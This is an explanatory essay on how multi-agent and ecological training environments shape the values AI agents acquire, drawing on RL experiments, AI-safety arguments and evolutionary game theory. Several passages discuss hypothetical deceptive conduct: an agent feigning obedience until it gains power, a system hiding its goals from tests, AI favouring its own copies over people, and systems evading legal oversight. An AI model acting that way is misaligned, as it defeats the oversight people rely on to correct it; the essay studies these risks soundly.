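# How the Social and Ecological Complexity of Training Environments Shapes the Values Agents Acquire

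## What it means for an environment to shape an agent's values

A learning agent is a system, such as an animal, robot or computer program, that changes how it acts based on the results of its actions. What it learns to do depends on its training environment, which consists of its tasks and rewards, the resources around it, the other agents and, for a language model, the texts it trains on. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) put pairs of agents with the same learning algorithm into simulated worlds where they gathered apples. The agents gathered fairly peacefully when apples grew back fast, but learned to shoot each other out of the game when apples were scarce, even though shooting itself earned no reward.

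Nobody programmed the agents to be peaceful or aggressive. Agents can also pick up trading, deception or rule-following from their environment. This raises the questions of which features of an environment produce which dispositions, and whether those dispositions last once the incentives behind them are gone. For example, an agent that leaves its neighbour alone only because food is plentiful may stop doing so when food runs short.

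### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a number called the reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a paper on multi-agent reinforcement learning, describes this process as a loop. The agent observes the state of its environment and acts. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent then updates its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes.

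The apple-gathering agents used a common version called Q-learning. Such an agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. α sets the size of the correction, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its full value. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes acts at random because it cannot learn the value of an action it never tries.

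When several agents learn in the same world, each usually treats the others as part of its environment. If one agent learns to shoot, its neighbour's environment changes, and the neighbour's old estimates become wrong.

### Selection over generations

Evolution changes the mix of traits in a population even if no individual learns anything, because agents inherit traits and some leave more copies than others. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a small example to show that learning and evolution can favour different conduct in the same environment. Copies of one agent must each choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and the rule in the other 20 percent, and every copy that makes the unrewarded choice leaves no offspring.

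A single copy does best by always choosing the task, since it then succeeds 80 percent of the time. But a lineage in which every copy does so dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule, and its chance of lasting twenty generations is 0.8^20, or about 1 percent. If a share p of the copies choose the task, the lineage's long-run growth depends on

0.8 log p + 0.2 log (1 − p)

which is largest at p = 0.8. An individual that follows this mixture succeeds only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), yet its lineage outgrows all others. The result leans on the assumption that all copies share the same luck. If each copy's luck were its own, always choosing the task would win.

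Selection and learning can also work together. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated prey and predators that inherit only a set of reward weights, which determine how good or bad it is to eat, move, see a predator or see another prey animal. Each newborn starts with a random neural network and has to learn how to behave. Selection determines what the prey find rewarding over hundreds of generations, while each animal learns within its own lifetime how to get those rewards. In most AI training, a designer writes the reward and only the learning takes place.

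### Self-play and autocurricula

Other agents also change how much there is to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a one-player version of Go in which the player must surround as much of the board as possible. The best plan is to line the edge with stones, and after that there is nothing left to discover. With an opponent, people are still learning the game after millennia, because each player's improvement sets the other a new problem. The paper calls the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

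Self-play, in which an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself, is the simplest way to create an environment with other agents in it. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) describes a version in which an agent learns by competing against a frozen copy of itself. Once the learner stops improving, its newly trained version replaces the frozen copy and another round begins. The learner therefore always has an opponent of about its own strength. Self-play brought TD-Gammon to the level of human experts at backgammon, and AlphaZero later mastered chess, shogi and Go with it.

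An autocurriculum can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, each new counter-strategy brings back an old one, and an agent that forgets how to beat its earlier versions may have to relearn how. Designers therefore usually keep a variety of old opponents in the training pool. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) adds that two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss eventually stop supplying new experience. An autocurriculum explains only how agents become more skilled, but whether they also learn to help or cheat each other depends on what the game rewards.

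### The donation game and its larger relatives

In the simplest game where helping involves a trade-off, two players choose at the same time whether to keep 1 point or give it up so that the other gets 3. Each cell of the table shows the row player's result first.

| | Other gives | Other keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Gives** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Keeps** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Keeping earns a player 3 instead of 2 if the other player gives, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player keeps. Each player therefore gains 1 point by keeping, whatever the other does, but if both keep, each earns 0 instead of the 2 they would have earned if both had given. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate.

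The donation game meets every condition on the standard checklist that Leibo and colleagues use for such games. Mutual giving beats both mutual keeping (2 > 0) and being the only giver (2 > −1). It also beats taking turns at exploiting each other, since two rounds of mutual giving bring each player 4 points, while one turn on each side brings 3 − 1 = 2. The checklist also requires a motive to refuse, either greed (3 > 2) or fear of being the only giver (0 > −1), and the donation game has both. A learner that plays once against a stranger should therefore learn to keep. Cooperation requires something more, such as repeated meetings or reputations, and mathematical models specify those conditions exactly.

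In a public goods game, each member of a group can contribute to something that benefits everyone, including those who contributed nothing. Cleanup, a widely used simulated version, has a polluted river and an orchard. The more pollution the agents clear, the more apples grow, but agents can't gather apples while they are cleaning, and an agent that never cleans can still eat the apples that the others' work produced.

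In a common-pool game, agents harvest from a shared stock that recovers slowly. Whatever one agent takes is unavailable to the others, so each has an incentive to take too much. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) uses a grid of resource tiles that become unavailable for a while after harvesting. Each agent is rewarded only for what it harvests itself, so any restraint must come from how the agents adapt to the state of the grid and to one another.

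### What "complexity" consists of

Social complexity means the demands that other agents place on an agent. These depend on how many other agents there are, how varied they are, whether the same ones meet again, how far their interests conflict, and whether they can communicate with, punish or reward each other. Ecological complexity means the demands of the non-social world, which come from scarcity, variability, and food or tasks that are hard to find or extract. The two are connected. *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (2020) points out that populations alter their own surroundings, for instance through predation, and later generations live with the results.

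The components need separate names because they pull in different directions. In the prey simulations of Kanagawa and Doya, predators with a wider bite made prey evolve a stronger liking for company, while a smaller food supply pushed the prey towards disliking it. Both changes make the world harsher, so harshness as such predicts neither outcome. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports a similar split for groups of language models: all-altruist groups lasted longest in a harsh environment, and groups with selfish members did better in a rich one. (Prompts made those models altruistic or selfish, so the experiment bears on which dispositions do well, not on which ones an environment teaches.)

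*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) comes closer to isolating one component. Four agents forage for fruit and greens, which lie on opposite sides of a map. They earn 1 point per step for eating both at once, but only 0.1 for eating one kind. At night, they lose points unless they are beside a campfire. With a heavy night penalty, the agents sat together at the fire, and after about 55,000 training iterations they began to trade. Each dropped half a unit of food, and if the partner did the same, they swapped places. The environment had no trade action; agents could only move, pick up food and put it down. With a light penalty or none, the same algorithm and actions produced almost no two-way exchange.

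Garbus and Pollack attribute the result to the long, idle periods agents spent with the same few neighbours. That is plausible, but the penalty also made it less rewarding to stay out and collect both foods alone, and the comparison cannot fully separate the two effects.

How partners behave matters as well as how often they meet. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026), cooperators learned to head for richer patches and so formed clusters. A clustering index was 24.7 when the defectors around them moved at random during training and 7.9 when the defectors were also learning. Sharing a reward removes the conflict of interest between agents. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) found that teams needed a shared reward to learn sophisticated coordination, but that it did not by itself make agents treat each other fairly.

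### Reward, ability, strategy and value

Suppose an agent has played the donation game thousands of times with one partner and now always gives. The points it collected are the reward. Recognising the partner and remembering the last round are abilities. If the agent gives only because its partner would otherwise stop giving, then giving is a strategy, a way of acting that lasts only as long as it earns reward in the current setting. If the agent would also give to a stranger it will never meet again, then giving is a value, meaning a disposition that still guides its choices when the reward that produced it is gone or the setting is new. A value in this sense need not be admirable, and an agent need not have feelings to hold one.

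The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that an agent trained on a reward does not necessarily want that reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. In the essay's words, it "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Researchers therefore have to observe the trained agent to learn what it pursues.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes video-game agents that kept their skills in new conditions but pursued an unintended goal. In one game, agents earned 10 points for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they ran past the coin and stopped at the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

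Their second example is closer to ecology. Agents earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless and fetching them only delayed the reward. Scarcity in training had taught them to hoard keys, and this habit counts as a value by the definition above, though a trivial one.

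Training scores can't reveal which values an agent has acquired. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on advanced AI systems, argues that quite different motives can earn the same reward. One system might pursue reward for its own sake, another might perform well to gain influence after training for some further end, and a third might follow a patchwork of narrow habits. These systems can behave alike in training and differ only later.

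### Tests that separate values from strategies

A transfer test checks whether behaviour learned in one setting appears with new partners, in new games or without the original reward.

The most direct test is to take away the reward, but the result is easy to misread. A trained network usually does not see the reward while it acts; the training procedure uses the reward only to update the network. If the updates stop as well, the agent will behave as before, whatever it has learned. A more informative test lets learning continue under the new conditions and measures how long the behaviour lasts. Brennan and colleagues analyse an agent that learns a rule of conduct in a setting where people reward it for following the rule, then moves to one that rewards only finishing tasks. If the agent weighs all its past experience, the time needed to undo the rule grows in proportion to how deeply the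 agent learned it. A limited memory makes the rule easier to undo. The agent can occasionally break the rule well before it stops following it most of the time. Durability is therefore a matter of degree, and a short test may count a behaviour as a value even though it would disappear in a longer test.

Testing agents with new partners can show whether they cooperate only with familiar ones. Garbus and Pollack kept agents' usual trading partners away from the campfire, leaving each agent with a member of the other pair. Some of these new pairings traded nothing, and some traded close to the practical maximum. But each agent saw each of the others through a separate input channel, so a failure to trade may only reflect lack of practice with that channel. The same problem applies to *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (2026). Average returns in a cooperative task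 were about 14 to 17 with familiar partners and between −1 and −20 with new ones, but the drop could come from lost skill as easily as from lost willingness.

The choice of new partner matters too. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that was supposed to learn a route between rewarding points but learned to imitate its companion instead. It would have looked well trained with any competent companion. But *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that the agent also followed an "anti-expert" that visited the points in the wrong order, despite the penalties.

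Changing the game revealed the coin and key habits, but such changes rarely identify a single explanation for an agent's behaviour. Agents that run to the right might be seeking the right-hand end or the tall wall there, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first explanation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) argues that nobody can yet show conclusively that an agent has learned such a substitute goal, partly because a wrong goal and a failed ability often produce similar behaviour. Researchers can also make the opposite error and mistake a good strategy for a value, since an agent may help in the new game just because helping is rewarded there too. For language models, changing the surrounding software also changes the setting. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which defines values as priorities that hold across situations, found that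 the values an agent displays shift with the program that connects the model to its tools.

Removing observation matters most for testing deception and norms that rest on punishment, since an agent that behaves well only under threat should stop when nobody can see it. A simple agent that can't tell whether it is observed will pass this test even if it has no relevant value. A capable agent may also pass, because it suspects a hidden observer. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* discusses a related check, in which developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that wants reward takes the offer, while one that wants influence after training refuses in order to hide its goal. Developers could not distinguish the second system from one that objects to the harm using this test alone.

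## The argument from human evolution to AI training

Human beings acquired their motives while living among other human beings. They want allies and status, resent cheats, and lie when it suits them, and some theories of human evolution trace these traits to the demands of group life. If those theories are right, agents that spend a long training in a rich simulated society might acquire similar motives, including some that would be dangerous in a powerful machine. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo developed this argument in *Multi-agent safety* (2020) and *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021). AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The argument has four premises:

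1. Competition and cooperation shaped human abilities and motives.
2. Agents in similar worlds would face similar demands.
3. These demands would come from the other agents more than from the reward function, the rule that assigns the reward.
4. Motives that were useful throughout training would survive a shorter, later training on real tasks.

If all four hold, an agent could start its real work with a desire for resources or power that no designer intended. Ngo meant the argument to describe what would follow if developers reached AGI by this route, and wrote in 2021 that not all eight claims seemed true as stated.

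### What group life did to people

Much of the evolutionary background comes from Leibo and colleagues' 2019 paper on autocurricula, which extends the idea to life as a whole. For example, early photosynthesising organisms produced most of the oxygen that many later organisms depended on. Challenges can come from rivals and from within a group whose members have conflicting interests.

Suppose people who share a fishing ground take too many fish. One person fishing less makes no noticeable difference, so the group needs a rule and a way to punish those who break it. But punishing people takes effort, and everyone would rather leave it to somebody else. The group may then hire guards, and someone has to keep the guards honest. Leibo and colleagues argue that each solution creates a new cooperation problem, so cooperation can drive a long series of inventions just as competition can.

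Most of this concerns abilities, but the paper comes closest to explaining motives when it discusses the self-domestication hypothesis. Small-scale societies often executed violent members, many of them young men. Over many generations, this would have made hot-tempered aggression rarer and people more tolerant of those outside their family. Greater tolerance may have helped language develop, and language made it easier to gossip about offenders and organise their punishment.

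Nobody can rerun human evolution to test the argument. Leibo and colleagues accept that autocurricula occur throughout animal evolution, although no other ape has accumulated inventions as humans have. They suggest that humans differ in their long cultural memory, which preserves old discoveries while people work on new ones. If so, the presence of other agents is not enough to produce a human-like mind, and a simulated society without culture may lack something essential. Biologists also disagree about how much of human intelligence is due to social life and how much to foraging.

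### Similar worlds and similar demands

Ngo imagines agents that compete for virtual food. To gather more, they might work out the physics of their simulated world, invent ways to communicate, or form coalitions. Ngo models this on human language, which spread because natural selection favoured people who left more descendants and language helped them do so.

The premise is most plausible for things that are useful in almost any world. Ngo's examples are gathering resources and building coalitions. The premise is much less plausible for particular feelings such as compassion or resentment, since agents can meet the same demand in different ways.

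"Similar worlds" can include worlds that reward opposite behaviour, such as the apple-gathering worlds with plentiful and with scarce apples. A rich multi-agent world could therefore favour either sharing or fighting, depending on how it is designed. Some features of human history may also be hard to build at all. Leibo and colleagues' open questions include how to create cumulative culture and self-domestication in a computer.

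Other agents may not be necessary. Ngo notes that a single agent in a complex environment could face challenges that play the same role. If so, a harsh landscape might also teach an agent to hoard. The chest-opening agents that kept collecting useless keys learned to do so without any rivals.

### Other agents and the reward function

Ngo predicts that the most interesting behaviour of agents trained in this way will be behaviour that the reward function does not directly encourage. Researchers would reward a simple task, such as gathering food, to make the agents compete and cooperate, but they would care much more about the skills that emerge than about the food.

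This would make the agents' motives hard to control. A designer could penalise bad behaviour, but it isn't clear what bad behaviour means in a simulated foraging world. Taking food from a rival might be an ordinary move in the game, and it has no particular counterpart in an AI system's office work. Penalties are easier to write for a system that practises the job it will later perform.

The premise is right that a simple reward can produce conduct nobody asked for, such as the shooting among the apple-gathering agents. But the reward function still determines whether the agents are competitors, and sharing the reward would remove their conflict of interest. The pressure comes from both the other agents and the reward function, so designers have more influence than the premise suggests, at least over how far the agents' interests conflict.

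### Whether motives survive retraining

Ngo compares human evolution to a long initial period of training, and the few years a person spends learning a modern job to fine-tuning, which is shorter training on a particular task. Evolution never selected people for accountancy, but they learn it quickly using general skills they already have, and they keep their older drives as they learn.

In Ngo's main example, an agent learns to amass resources because doing so is useful throughout its initial training. Developers then fine-tune it to be the chief executive of a company, where they do not want it to amass resources for itself. The agent might lose its old goal, or it might keep the goal and infer that it can best achieve it by acting obediently until it has more power. In both cases the agent would look like a good chief executive, but in the second it would be dangerous later. Ngo thinks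 the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one additional inference, while the first requires fine-tuning to remove a goal that the initial training reinforced for a very long time.

Ngo's argument concerns how an agent acquires goals. The better-known argument, which Ngo associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that resources and survival help an agent achieve almost any goal. It starts with an agent that already has goals.

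The human comparison gives the premise some support, since people still crave sugar and fat even where food is plentiful and the craving harms them. But learning a job does not change the genes that built those cravings, whereas fine-tuning changes the same parameters that hold what the agent learned before. Human drives may therefore be a poor guide to how well an AI system's motives resist retraining. The "one additional inference" is also demanding, because the agent has to plan beyond its current task and understand that its conduct now affects what it will be able to do later. A simple forager that likes collecting things can do neither, so fine-tuning might simply replace its habit.

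The length and timing of each phase of training also matter. Ngo suggested rewarding agents for obeying human instructions during the long first phase. A commenter objected that this might fail in the same way as retraining the chief executive, because agents that already want to survive and gather resources could obey only to further those goals. Ngo shared this concern but hoped that starting early would help, comparing this to introducing a new task 20 percent of the way through training instead of 99 percent. This fits Brennan and colleagues' finding that a deeply learned rule takes longer to undo. However, neither Ngo's argument nor the human analogy shows how much retraining would be enough.

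### Honesty arose among other agents too

Ngo's second essay calls multi-agent training one of the most dangerous ways to build AGI. Competition with other people plausibly gave humans their skill at deception and manipulation and their desire for power. A system trained only to answer questions might be safer and less likely to pursue its own goals.

One commenter replied that honesty arose in the same way. Human virtues and vices both evolved among other humans, and the commenter saw no clear reason why an AI system trained in a society should inherit only the vices. Another answered that honesty evolved only because groups benefited from it and could either help members make believable commitments or put liars at a disadvantage. An AI system that learns alone, in a more or less fixed environment of humans, faces no such pressure. A population of AI systems might, but the conditions that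 favour cooperation over competition seemed fragile to this commenter.

The first commenter took this as support, since a training environment could include the pressures that made people honest. The two then disagreed mainly about whether those pressures would exist by default. If they have to be designed, the danger depends on factors such as whether agents meet again and can detect and punish lies, and a general appeal to human evolution cannot settle how serious it is.

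Even then, agents might be honest only with one another. The second commenter quoted a calculation by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that shows how selection can limit kindness to a particular circle. Suppose a rare gene makes its carriers jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a 1 in 10 risk of death. On average, ten children survive for each rescuer who drowns. What happens to the gene depends on how likely the child is to carry it:

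| Child rescued | Chance of carrying the gene | Copies saved per copy lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own child or sibling | 1/2 | 5 |
| Grandchild, nephew or niece | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 1.25 |
| First cousin once removed | 1/16 | 0.6 |

A gene for helping relatives spreads only if the help saves more copies of the gene than it loses. By the same reasoning, a population of AI systems could come to favour close copies of themselves without favouring people. Reputation and repeated dealings can extend cooperation beyond relatives, but only to those whose reactions affect the agent.

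### Does kindness depend on human details?

Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes the hopeful version of the argument in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). That version holds that growing up among others commonly makes people kind. On this view, most people are not sociopaths, and those who only pretend to care about others tend to get caught, so an AI system raised in similar conditions might also find it easiest to care sincerely.

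Soares gives four reasons for doubt. Kindness helped human ancestors form alliances, but an agent could form them by building a record of honesty, making its thinking easy to inspect, or merging with its allies. Human kindness also has many adjustable details, such as how long patience lasts and how people guard against exploitation, and different settings might produce something no human would call kind. Empathy may depend on how human brains work. Finally, an intelligent system may revise its own motives. If it is kind only when it can see a smiling person, it could resolve the inconsistency by extending its kindness to distant people or by dropping kindness altogether.

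*Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers one guess about why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. Early humans may have predicted one another by using their own brains as a template, and this imitation may have affected their own feelings, producing empathy. An AI system has no toes or human nervous system to use as a template, so it has to build its model of people from scratch. The material adds that human kindness also depended on culture, citing the role of Christian universalism in ending most slavery. It also argues that an AI system raised like a human child would not react to that upbringing as a child does.

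Both texts present the story about empathy as a hypothesis. The point about alternatives to kindness is the most damaging to the hopeful argument and depends least on that hypothesis. Different motives can earn the same reward, so an agent that keeps promises to protect its reputation may do just as well as one that cares about its partner.

Supporters of shard theory reply that this argument is wrong about where values come from. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley of work by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, describes values as influences on decisions that are built up by reward and become active in particular contexts. A person tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. After many such events, the person is drawn to do things for friends.

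On this view, evolution produced a learning process, which in turn produces each person's values. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that human evolution is a bad analogy for AI training, partly because the sudden growth of human capabilities had causes specific to evolution. Shard theorists would rather study how people come to care about others during their lives, much as the Wright brothers studied birds without repeating their evolution. They note that blind people miss many of the sights that trigger innate rewards but do not seem to care less about others, which suggests that the process tolerates some variation. An agent that already values kindness also has a reason, when reflecting on its values, to avoid changes that would remove that kindness.

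Some supporters of shard theory agree with Soares that kindness will not appear by default and that recreating the pressures of human evolution would be a hopeless way to produce it. They disagree with him about whether developers can produce it by other means. Neither side gives much support to the idea that a simulated society would make AI systems kind. Critics add that human kindness is a limited model, since few people extend it to the animals they eat, and humans could one day be weaker than AI systems.

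Kaj Sotala is more optimistic in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023). An AI system has to predict what people want in order to follow instructions well. Sotala suggests that caring about people needs only one more component, which makes the system value people getting what they want. Language models already predict people fairly well without human-like brains, and some autistic people learn through explicit reasoning to understand others better than most people do. But the dispute is about the extra component. In Sotala's own example, a servant who hates a despot must still predict the despot's wishes to avoid punishment. Sotala also warns that an AI system might come to care about only one person or group.

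The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks here only for himself, questions what would follow if Soares were right about alien motives. An AI system with unlimited power over the world might need nearly perfect values, but developers can aim for something less demanding, such as a system that follows instructions safely and lets people correct it. Image classifiers are alien in the sense that a doctored picture can make them mistake a gorilla for a school bus. But a system that behaves strangely on some inputs can still behave normally on the ones that matter, and its strangeness need not lead it to seize power. Carlsmith accepts that this becomes hard to ensure if the system pursues long-term goals creatively and persistently, because power would help it achieve them. A training world that rewarded hoarding and coalition-building could make that problem worse.

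### Competition between firms and states

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the real economy already makes AI systems compete. Developers therefore do not need to simulate a society to create that competition. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions because they differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new systems from old ones, and customers adopt some systems more widely than others.

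Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught breaking it. The second system has more options and will do better whenever breaking the law secretly is profitable. Companies and armies that hold back may lose customers or wars, so they hand over more decisions to AI and weaken their safeguards. AI systems might still cooperate with one another, but they would have little reason to return human favours once people had nothing useful to offer. Hendrycks compares this to how rarely people cooperate with ravens.

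The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine*, object that the same three conditions apply to dog breeding, which has produced many obedient and gentle animals. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decided which AI systems to build and release; GPT-5 is not the offspring of a GPT-4 that competed in the wild. If buyers and developers reject deceptive or power-hungry systems, those traits become a disadvantage, even in a fiercely competitive market.

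That is a good reply to the claim that competition by itself produces selfishness, but the outcome could still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that people also breed fighting dogs, and that an army might select AI systems for lethality. Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe, so, as Hendrycks notes, a system that merely appears useful may spread just as well as one that is. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system that deceives its selectors to protect itself must already be selfish, so selection does not explain where the selfishness came from. One possible source, following Ngo's argument, is a competitive training world, where an agent could acquire such motives before any customer sees it.

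Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that natural selection could make AI systems dangerous if they began to copy themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money. Boudry's essay in Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels now make a similar distinction between breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They warn that evolving AI could be dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence. Boudry thinks such a scenario is further away than they suggest.

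### The route AI development took

The leading AI systems started as large language models that developers trained to predict human-written text, rather than as agents in simulated societies. Developers then trained them further on conversations and tasks. In 2020, Ngo thought GPT-3, an early large language model, was the existing system closest to the pattern of long general training followed by short specific training, but was unsure whether it made sense to say the model had motivations.

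This history most weakens the premise that AI systems would face demands like those early humans faced. A model that predicts the next word of a story about a famine does not have to find food, and no rival gains if it fails. This history also weakens the premise that the pressure comes mainly from other agents. In 2021, Ngo contrasted GPT-3, which developers trained directly to produce language, with humans, who developed language because it helped them with something else.

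The claim about human evolution also matters for language models because they train on text written by people who competed and cooperated, and that text is full of promises, lies and moral judgements. Carlsmith points out that evolving animals had no concept of genetic fitness that could become a motive, whereas a language model may have learned human concepts of honesty and goodness before anyone trains it to be honest. It may also have learned human ways of deceiving people. Experiments on language models are needed to determine which of these become lasting dispositions and which a model can only describe.

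The premise that early motives survive later training could also still hold, but the surviving motives would be dispositions the model learned from text rather than a forager's desire to hoard. The rest of Ngo's argument would regain force if developers further trained language models for a long time among other learning agents and rewarded them for outcompeting those agents.

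## Mathematical models of selection for cooperation, honesty and norms

Many of the disputes about human evolution were about conditions, such as whether agents meet again and whether they can catch a liar. Mathematical models specify these conditions exactly. Researchers assume a population, a game and a rule that determines which agents leave more copies, then work out which traits spread. The result holds only where the assumptions do, but the model shows which feature of the environment produces it.

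In the donation game, a player who gives loses 1 point, and the other player gains 3. Suppose that players leave offspring in proportion to their points and that offspring inherit their parent's choice. If partners meet only once and at random, givers die out. Giving can spread instead if partners are related or meet again.

### Relatives and repeated meetings

Suppose a player meets a relative who makes the same choice with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of a population in which a share x of the players give. A giver can then expect

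2r + (1 − r)(3x − 1)

points, and a keeper can expect 3x(1 − r). The difference is 3r − 1, so givers do better whenever r is above 1/3, however many of them there are. For any cost c and benefit b, the condition is

r > c/b

This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines r, in the rule's genetic form, as the probability that a gene in the helper and the matching gene in the recipient descend from the same ancestral copy. Full siblings (r = 1/2) should therefore give to each other in the donation game, while half-siblings (1/4) and first cousins (1/8) should not. Selection favored saving a cousin in Haldane's drowning-child example only because the benefit there was ten times the cost. Anything else that pairs givers with givers has the same effect as kinship. Researchers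 have tested the rule on evolving robots.

In self-play, an agent that treats its partner as part of the environment learns to keep rather than give. It compares the rewards for the two actions with its partner's behavior held fixed, and keeping earns more. This happens even though the agent meets only copies of itself, which might suggest that relatedness r is 1 and that it should learn to give. Hamilton's rule predicts which lineages grow, and an individual learner can move in the opposite direction from that prediction.

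Now suppose that the players are unrelated, but that after each round they play another with probability w. Both use tit-for-tat, which gives in the first round and then copies the partner's previous choice. A player who keeps once saves 1 point. If there is another round, the partner retaliates, which costs the player 3 points, so the expected loss is 3w. Keeping once is a bad idea if 3w > 1, or in general if

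w > c/b

The threshold is again 1/3. Keeping in every round gives the same condition, because it earns 3 points once, while mutual giving earns 2 points per round over an average of 1/(1 − w) rounds.

Relatedness above its threshold helps even the first few givers. Repeated interaction doesn't help the first tit-for-tat player, who loses a point to each new partner in a population of keepers and gains nothing. Tit-for-tat spreads only once its share of the population exceeds (1 − w)/2w, which is half at w = 0.5 but only about 6 percent at w = 0.9. Longer relationships (higher w) therefore make cooperation much easier to start as well as to maintain. Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable to mistakes, because one accidental refusal sets off a chain of retaliation. In long games, a more forgiving player can overlook up to two-thirds of refusals without making exploitation profitable.

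Reputation can replace repeated meetings. If players refuse to help known keepers, giving can survive when the chance of knowing a partner's reputation is above c/b, again 1/3. In an idealised model of a fixed network, givers prosper by clustering if players have fewer than b/c neighbours on average, here three. Adding agents to a training environment may therefore make cooperation harder unless the agents can recognise one another or learn about one another's past.

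### Selection on preferences

These conditions describe actions but not the motives behind them. To study dispositions, economists let selection act on preferences, using the indirect evolutionary approach that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. Each agent chooses whatever best satisfies its preferences and earns points from the result, and these points determine which preferences spread.

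*Evolutionarily stable preferences*, a review of this field, argues that selecting preferences differs fundamentally from selecting strategies. A strategy only describes behaviour, whereas a preference is much like a value because it guides an individual even in completely new situations.

Which preferences selection favors depends heavily on whether others can see them. Suppose one player proposes how to split 10 points, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. A responder who hates unfair splits refuses anything below 4. If proposers can see this preference, they offer 4, whereas a responder who accepts any split gets 1, so the preference spreads. If proposers cannot see it and such responders are rare, proposers offer 1, the responder refuses and gets nothing, and the preference disappears. Visible spite can spread for the same reason as visible fairness, so making preferences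 visible does not guarantee that selection favors kindness.

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved a general version of this result. A stable outcome must be efficient if agents can observe each other's preferences, and it must be a Nash equilibrium if they cannot. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent could earn more by changing only its own choice. In the donation game, universal keeping is therefore unstable when preferences are observable, and universal giving is unstable when they are not.

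Keeping fails when preferences are visible because agents who like to match their partner's choice can do better. With selfish partners they keep and earn 0, like everyone else. But two of them who recognise each other can both give and earn 2, so they spread.

Dekel and colleagues found that even a small chance of fully observing a partner's preferences can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium that would be stable if preferences were hidden. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that this result depends on the signal being rare but fully revealing. If signals are instead frequent but almost uninformative, every equilibrium in which deviating leaves an agent strictly worse off remains stable.

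### Partly moral preferences

When preferences are hidden and matching is random, selection favours selfishness. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) keeps preferences hidden but drops the assumption of random matching. People often deal with relatives, neighbours, or others of the same culture or religion, so they tend to meet people similar to themselves.

The strength of this tendency is the index of assortativity, σ. It is the probability that an agent meets a certain type if it is that type itself, minus the probability if it is not, when one of the types is very rare. Random matching gives σ = 0, and σ = 1 means that each type meets only itself. Alger and Weibull found that selection favours agents with the utility function

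U(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

where x is the agent's own choice, y is its partner's, and π is the number of points the agent earns. The first term is self-interest. The second is what the agent would earn if its partner made the same choice, which resembles Kant's test of whether one could want everybody to act in the same way. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality, and the stable degree is κ = σ.

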